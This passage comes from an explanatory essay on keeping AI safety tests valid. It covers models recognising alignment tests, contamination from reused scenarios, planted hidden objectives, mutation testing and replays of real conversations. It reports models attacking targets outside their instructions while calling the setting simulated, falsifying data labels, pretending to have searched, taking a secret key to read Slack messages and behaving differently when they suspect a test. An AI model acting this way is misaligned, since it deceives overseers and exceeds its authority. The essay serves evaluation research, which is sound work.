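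So awareness can explain the whole drop only if the newer models recognised almost every scenario. That is possible, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Looking only at runs in which the model never mentioned a test may not settle the matter. A model is probably most likely to raise the possibility of a test when it is close to doing something drastic, so the runs without any mention may be the ones in which it was least inclined to do so.

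The OpenAI models moved in the other direction, with the attack rate rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for Sol and 32% for Astra. The share of runs in which the model stated that the results of its actions were fabricated also rose, from under 10% to 24% to 89%. Astra may have attacked more because it thought nothing was real or because it was better at getting past obstacles, but in either case it attacked a target outside its instructions.

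For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated. The July attack supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated.

### Does reuse make recognition worse?

None of these measurements shows that models recognise a test because developers have used it before. The 100 scenarios were new, but the newer Claude models still often suspected an alignment test. They may have been better at spotting odd details, or their training may have made them more alert to tests of this kind. Some may also have read about the July attack, which AISI made public on 4 August. A model that can recognise tests in general doesn't need to have met a particular one, unlike Volkswagen's software, which depended on a known test schedule.

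Reusing a test does not by itself enable a model to recognise it. A developer can run a private scenario on ten successive models, and the eleventh will not recognise it unless some trace of the scenario has got into its training. A scenario that a researcher has run only once but described in a popular article may be much easier to recognise, so the number of runs is a poor measure of how worn out a test is, as it is with Thresholdout.

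An experiment could separate the effect of exposure from that of greater capability. Researchers would take a few hundred scenarios that had been public for some time, commission new ones from people who had not seen the originals' results, and match the two groups for topic, length, format and realism. People could rate the realism, but a better check would be to use an older model trained before any of the scenarios appeared. If that model flags both groups as likely tests equally often, the new scenarios are a fair match. Zhang and colleagues similarly commissioned arithmetic problems to match GSM8k.

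The researchers would then run both groups on a recent model whose training data postdate the old scenarios but not the new ones. Hypothetical results might look like this:

| | Old, published scenarios | New, matched scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| **Older model suspects a test** | 10% | 10% |
| **Recent model suspects a test** | 60% | 45% |

The recent model is 35 percentage points more suspicious even of scenarios it cannot have met. That part of the rise comes from greater capability or other changes in training. The extra 15 points on the old scenarios are the effect of exposure:

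(60 − 10) − (45 − 10) = 15

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, the researchers would need roughly 230 scenarios in each group. Running 23 scenarios ten times each would not be enough, because repeated runs of one scenario are not independent.

A third group of scenarios, used on earlier models but never published or trained on, would show whether private reuse matters. The researchers should also record the models' behaviour as well as their suspicions, since a model may recognise an old scenario and still treat it like any other task. They could also change the names and setting of some old scenarios while keeping the plot. If suspicion then fell to the level seen with new scenarios, the models had probably remembered the surface details.

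A developer could test this more cleanly by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes documents about the scenarios. Any difference beyond chance in how often they recognise the tests would come from those documents. If the difference were small, replacing old scenarios with new ones in the same style would do little to stop models from recognising tests, and developers would do better to make the scenarios more realistic.

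## How can an old test set be checked and renewed?

Software testers can check whether a test set would catch a new fault by putting one into the product on purpose and running the tests. They call this fault seeding, and it gives them evidence that a long run of good scores can't. Gerald Weinberg described the idea in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* in the early 1970s. He borrowed it from an American air-defence system that put artificial aircraft on radar screens, which kept the operators alert and showed how many real aircraft they were likely to miss.

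Harlan Mills of IBM used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remained in a program. If testers plant S faults and the tests catch s of them, along with n real faults that nobody knew about, the estimated number of real faults is:

N ≈ n × S / s

If testers plant 20 faults, catch 15 of them, and find 6 real faults, then N, the estimated total number of real faults, is about 8, so about two remain. This estimate is rough because, with so few planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. The formula also assumes that real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones. If they are only half as likely to be caught, the program started with about 16 real faults and ten remain.

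Regular seeding could have settled whether the falling failure rate in Feldt's records from Ericsson came from a better product or weaker tests. If the team had planted 20 faults across the product each year and the tests had kept catching about 15, the falling rate would have pointed to a better product. If the tests had caught 15 in the first year and 3 in the fourth, that would have shown they had become worse at finding faults.

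### Mutation testing

Mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971, automates fault seeding. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every mutant. A test "kills" a mutant by failing on it, and the suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it kills.

These are eight mutants of the car-park program, as it stood after the programmer had typed 20 instead of 2 for the Sunday price:

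| Change to the program | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| A stay of exactly 30 minutes is no longer free | 2 |
| Part hours round down instead of up | 3 and 5 |
| The weekday price is $4 instead of $3 | 3 to 7 |
| The maximum charge is $25 instead of $24 | 9 |
| The check for an exit before the entry is missing | 10 |
| The Sunday price is $21 instead of $20 | none |
| An exit at the same minute as the entry gives an error | none |
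| Charges of $24 or more become $24, instead of charges above $24 | none |

The suite kills five of the eight mutants. No test could kill the last one, because a charge of exactly $24 stays the same either way. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score, which becomes five out of seven, or 71%. Finding equivalent mutants can take a lot of work in a large program.

The programmer learns from the surviving Sunday mutant that she has no Sunday test. She writes one, expecting a charge of $2 for an hour, but the program charges $20, and she finds her real mistake. However, even a perfect mutation score would not have led her to test overnight stays, because mutants are made by altering existing code, and she never wrote any for stays past midnight.

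*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults from open-source programs. For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also detected mutants that the other tests had missed. A suite that is good at detecting mutants will therefore often be good at catching real faults too, but about a quarter of the real faults had no such link.

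### Models with planted faults

A developer can train a language model to misbehave in a particular way, then have people who don't know what the fault is look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the programs that score answers during training. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data discovered this hidden aim, while a fourth team that could only chat with the model did not.

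*AuditBench* (2026) extends this approach to 56 models with different hidden behaviours, many of them also trained not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model with a choice of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target model, which is some evidence against relying on a fixed list of prompts. Success also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The agent found behaviours more easily when models had learned them from documents rather than from examples of the behaviour, and more thorough training against confessing made them even harder to find.

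A test's catch rate therefore depends on the planted faults as well as on the test. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, Solanke (2026) also concludes that researchers should test auditing tools instead of assuming they work.

A few ordinary prompts can reveal problems that a more sophisticated check misses. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a detector that measures a model's internal activity, rather than its answers, on 16 pairs of contrasting prompts. The researchers tried it on 14 models, including some whose safety training had been removed. Two models passed the detector's reference threshold but complied with 100% and 97% of the harmful requests on a test of 20 prompts from a public benchmark.

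To check its own benchmark, a developer could retrain copies of its current model and count how many the benchmark flags. The earlier example had 50 prompts in each of 16 categories, and the developer investigated any category with three or more failures. A seeding trial of that set might go like this:

| Planted fault | Copies trained | Copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with 10% of requests about stalking, in English | 10 | 9 |
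| Complies with the same requests, but only in Zulu | 10 | 2 |
| Sends private files to strangers when it controls a computer | 10 | 2 |
| None, but the same amount of extra training | 10 | 2 |

The last row is the control. The set flags two copies in ten when there is no fault to find, so its results for the second and third faults are no better than false alarms. The developer now knows that the set still detects the first fault but needs new items for the other two. The trial takes 40 short training runs, and the developer has to keep the faulty copies secure.

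### How much do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Researchers plant faults partly because natural ones are inconvenient to study. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses small datasets to produce clear, controlled failures, such as a model that has learned five ways to cheat on graded tasks. Clear failures like this are probably easier to catch than natural ones. For instance, expert testers of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which flattered users, noticed only that it felt slightly off.

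Some natural faults may also appear only under conditions that nobody has thought to include when planting faults. Souly and colleagues warn that their tests could miss a model that sabotages safety research only when it is highly confident it won't get caught. A failed seeding trial is therefore more informative than a successful one. A test set that misses a blatant planted fault will almost certainly miss a subtle natural one of the same kind, but a test set that catches the blatant fault may still miss the subtle one.

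Developers can also try a test on old checkpoints that they rejected or withdrew, since these have faults that arose naturally. OpenAI, for example, could run any new test for flattery on the withdrawn version of GPT-4o. A test that did not flag the model would need more work. This check takes no extra training, but a developer has only a few such models, all with faults that somebody has already discovered.

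### Comparing old prompts with new ones

A developer can plant faults to measure what a test set can catch. To find out how much reuse has inflated a score, the developer needs new items written by the same method as the old ones, so that scores on the two sets can be compared. Recht and colleagues did this for images, and Zhang and colleagues did it for arithmetic.

In a hypothetical safety test, a model handles 990 of 1,000 old prompts safely but only 960 of 1,000 new ones. The failure rate is 1% on the old prompts and 4% on the new ones. This gap of three percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

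A higher failure rate on the new prompts might just mean that they are harder. Running both sets on an older model, one finished before the old set existed, can check this. If that model fails 10% of both, the sets are equally difficult and the gap comes from something that happened since. The cause could be contamination, training on similar cases, selection or recognition of the old prompts. The comparison measures the combined effect of these and can't separate them.

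Recreating a test set by its original method is harder for attacks than for arithmetic problems. Red-teamers often keep only the prompts that defeat a particular model, so anyone recreating their set has to filter new prompts with the same model, which its developer may have withdrawn. If they filter with the latest release instead, the new set will contain only prompts that defeat that release, making the release look worse than it is.

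The comparison also requires many prompts when failures are rare. A developer needs about 2,300 prompts in each set to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. Running the same model on both sets does not reduce this number as pairing would, because the sets contain different prompts.

### Repeated tries and close variants

When models score near the maximum on a test set, the easiest way to learn more from it is to require more than one good answer. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built at Google from 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The team kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

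The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 2 points to about 12.

Requiring several correct tries in a row lowers scores partly through simple arithmetic. A model that gets 97% of single tries right, with independent failures, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter rule also magnifies random error along with real differences, so a wider spread in scores does not by itself make two models easier to tell apart. The extra tries and variants do help, because they supply more data and show which tasks a model can't do reliably.

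*Humanity's First Exam* tests everyday ability, but the same approach works for safety. OpenAI published results from a simulated task in which Apollo Research looked for falsified data labels. GPT-6 Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

A benchmark that includes only one version of a test can give a poor idea of how a model behaves in another version. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises and counted how often it attacked targets outside them. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

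Running four variants of a test four times each takes 16 runs instead of one, and someone has to write the variants and check that the right answer hasn't changed. Because the variants are near-copies, they also have the same gaps as the original. They restore some sensitivity to a saturated test set but add little coverage.

### Rotating the items around a shared core

Examination boards replace most of their questions regularly because candidates pass old ones on. To compare results between years, they repeat some questions, called anchor items. A common rule of thumb is that anchors should make up at least a fifth of the test. A safety team could do the same, with a core of prompts that stays in every version of its benchmark:

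| | Core prompts | Rotating prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier release | 82% safe | 80% safe (old prompts) |
| Later release | 88% safe | 78% safe (new prompts) |

The later release did better on the core and worse on the rest. Item response theory can reconcile the two results. In its simplest form, with a discrimination of 1, the formula given earlier becomes:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

For simplicity, treat all the prompts in each group as equally difficult. On the core, the difficulty b is the same for both releases, so the change in ability is:

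ln(0.88 / 0.12) − ln(0.82 / 0.18) ≈ 0.48

The earlier release's 80% on the old rotating prompts corresponds to 1.39 on this scale. Adding 0.48 gives 1.87, so the later release should score about 87% on the old prompts. It scored 78% on the new prompts because they are harder, and the developer can report that the model has improved.

This conclusion depends entirely on the core. If the core prompts had leaked into the later release's training data, the rise from 82% to 88% might be memorisation, and the developer would wrongly attribute a lack of progress to hard new prompts. Boards watch for anchor items whose results change much more than the others' and drop them. The core also has to be neither too easy nor too hard, since prompts that every model passes can't help link the two tests. The method also assumes that one number describes how safe a model is, although retraining can make a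 model better at refusing fraud and worse at refusing drug questions.

Rotating prompts keeps a test set fresh and preserves the trend, but someone has to write new prompts for every version. Many benchmarks don't get even basic upkeep. Solanke found stale code repositories for 137 of 195 safety benchmarks and stale datasets for 96, and argues that maintenance should count as part of a benchmark's quality.

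### Where new items can come from

Keeping prompts private helps prevent contamination, though Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that it delays saturation. Outsiders also can't check private prompts for mistakes. Kelly and colleagues compromise by publishing about a fifth of their prompts, chosen to represent the whole. If models later do much better on the public part than on the rest, contamination is a likely reason. The public part has only about 110 prompts, so a small gap could be due to chance.

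Outsiders can also supply new items. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is offering $50,000 in prizes in a three-week contest for tasks that still defeat leading models. Yu and colleagues recommend a permanent version of this for safety, in which red-teamers submit attacks, somebody validates them, and each addition goes into a numbered version of the benchmark with credit to its contributor. Such submissions can reveal failures that the benchmark's creators would never have thought of. But contributors will send in whatever defeats today's models, so the selection effect that made successor models look better than they were on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks applies here too.

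Language models can write scenarios much faster than people can. The digital bank Nubank uses simulated customers to screen its customer-service agents before release, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The simulations exposed several regressions, including a faulty configuration that stopped the agent from using its tools. However, any tool that could change data returned an invented response, so the simulations could not show whether an agent would damage real records. Generating scenarios is a quick way to restore variety to a test set, but the scenarios tend to resemble one another.

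An automated attacker that adapts to each model keeps a test difficult as models improve. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that adjust to its replies over several turns, including when they made many attempts. With an adaptive attacker, though, no two releases face the same prompts. A safer model could get a lower score if next year's attacker is stronger, so to compare two releases, a developer has to run the same version of the attacker against both, with the same number of attempts. An attacker that finds nothing may be weak, which the developer can check by running it on a model with a planted fault.

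People can also adapt a test by hand. OpenAI repeatedly revised a scenario in which an agent finds a message board full of improper instructions, to make misbehaviour more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra never did. If OpenAI judged its revisions by how Sol behaved, some of that difference comes from the revisions.

### Replaying recent conversations

All these methods start from what somebody thinks might go wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from what users have recently done. They developed the method at OpenAI, which used it for the forecasts about GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 described earlier. It has five steps:

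1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed grader, and record the rates as predictions.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations to see whether the predictions were right.

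The last step makes it possible to measure the test's accuracy. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared the replays with OpenAI's existing benchmark of challenging prompts. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, and the benchmark did so 54% of the time. These percentages match 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, so they probably come from few cases. Even so, the benchmark was little better than chance at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink in real use.

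For GPT-5.4, a forecast that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the replays, because many rates hardly moved. The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. However, when they applied the search for new misbehaviour to an earlier release, GPT-5.1, they found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before users encountered it.

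Replays also look much less like tests. The team asked GPT-5.2 to sort finished transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of replays. Private tests were as easy to spot as public ones. The model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, which suggests that new items in an old format would be just as recognisable.

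Realistic replays are harder to make when a model acts as an agent, because it may request a file or website that the original conversation never touched. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the responses, using the original conversation and a copy of the code. In the team's experiments, a judge shown a real and a simulated ending side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of cases without this material and 49.5% with all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

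OpenAI used the method to compare Astra with Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times with Sol and 34 times with Astra, a 53% drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance (z ≈ 3.8). Serious misbehaviour means actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. In one case, Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Flags for searching for credentials were more frequent with Astra than with Sol.

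Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of these replays and Sol in 2.8%, so some of the improvement might have come from Astra being more cautious because it suspected a test. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out that the models sometimes suspected a test without writing it down.

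*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Astra improved only two- to threefold in realistic settings, much less than in the test where cheating fell from 55.4% to zero. The results of the simulated workplace tasks support this. With the confirmation instructions that users get by default, harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. But a reduction of this size is still substantial, and it is better evidence about ordinary work than a perfect score on a test that OpenAI designed after an incident with earlier models.

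Replays also have limits. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations can't show how people will use an ability that earlier models lacked. Rates of misbehaviour also vary a good deal over a single model's lifetime, so the sample needs to be recent.

The method is hardest for outsiders to use because they don't have the conversations. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. In 64% of comparisons, the team could still use WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less.

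Yu and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to connect an old benchmark to real use. They multiply a model's failure rate in each category by how common such requests are in WildChat. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, the calculation goes as follows:

| Category | Requests refused | Share of real requests | Estimated failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
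| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

(The last two rows show what the paper's formula gives, which differs from the results printed in the paper.) The refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, but the estimated failures differ by a factor of about 800. A developer can update the weights whenever usage changes, without writing new prompts. The estimates are crude because real requests in a category may be much milder than the benchmark's, and the calculation leaves out how much harm each failure does.

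### Does changing the test break the record?

The main objection to renewing a test set is that scores from different releases can no longer be compared. OpenAI's three different sets of scores for GPT-5.1 show how confusing this gets.

The usual reply is to run the old and new sets together on at least one release:

| | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Release A | 98.5% | not run |
| Release B | 98.9% | 84% |
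| Release C | not run | 89% |

Release B has scores on both sets, so a reader can compare A with B on the old set and B with C on the new one. The gap between the sets can differ from model to model, so subtracting 15 points from A's score may not accurately estimate how it would have done on the new set. If the developer still has A's weights, it can run A on the new set. The developer should also keep running C on the old set as a regression test.

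OpenAI did something like this in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests less than three weeks after Astra's release, ran Astra on the new versions as well, and published those results in an appendix to the system card. It also reports scores on old and new versions of its health benchmark side by side. Sol and Astra both score 95.5 on the older HealthBench Consensus, but Astra leads 64.7 to 60.5 on the newer HealthBench Professional. OpenAI recommends the newer set for measuring further progress and says gains on it have predicted gains on other held-out tests much better.

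An overlap requires an extra run of each set, which is little work compared with training a model. Keeping the old test in working order is harder, because the developer has to preserve the grader and its instructions as well as the prompts. If the grader is a language model, its maker may withdraw it. The overlap can also mislead if the developer built the new set from release B's failures, since release C would then look better than it should.

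Official guidance supports renewing old tests but gives little detail. ISTQB's 2024 syllabus advises software testers to modify existing tests and data and to write new tests when the old ones stop finding defects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), asks organisations to assess regularly whether their metrics are still appropriate and to update them. The framework doesn't specify how often to do this, or what result should lead a developer to retire a test.
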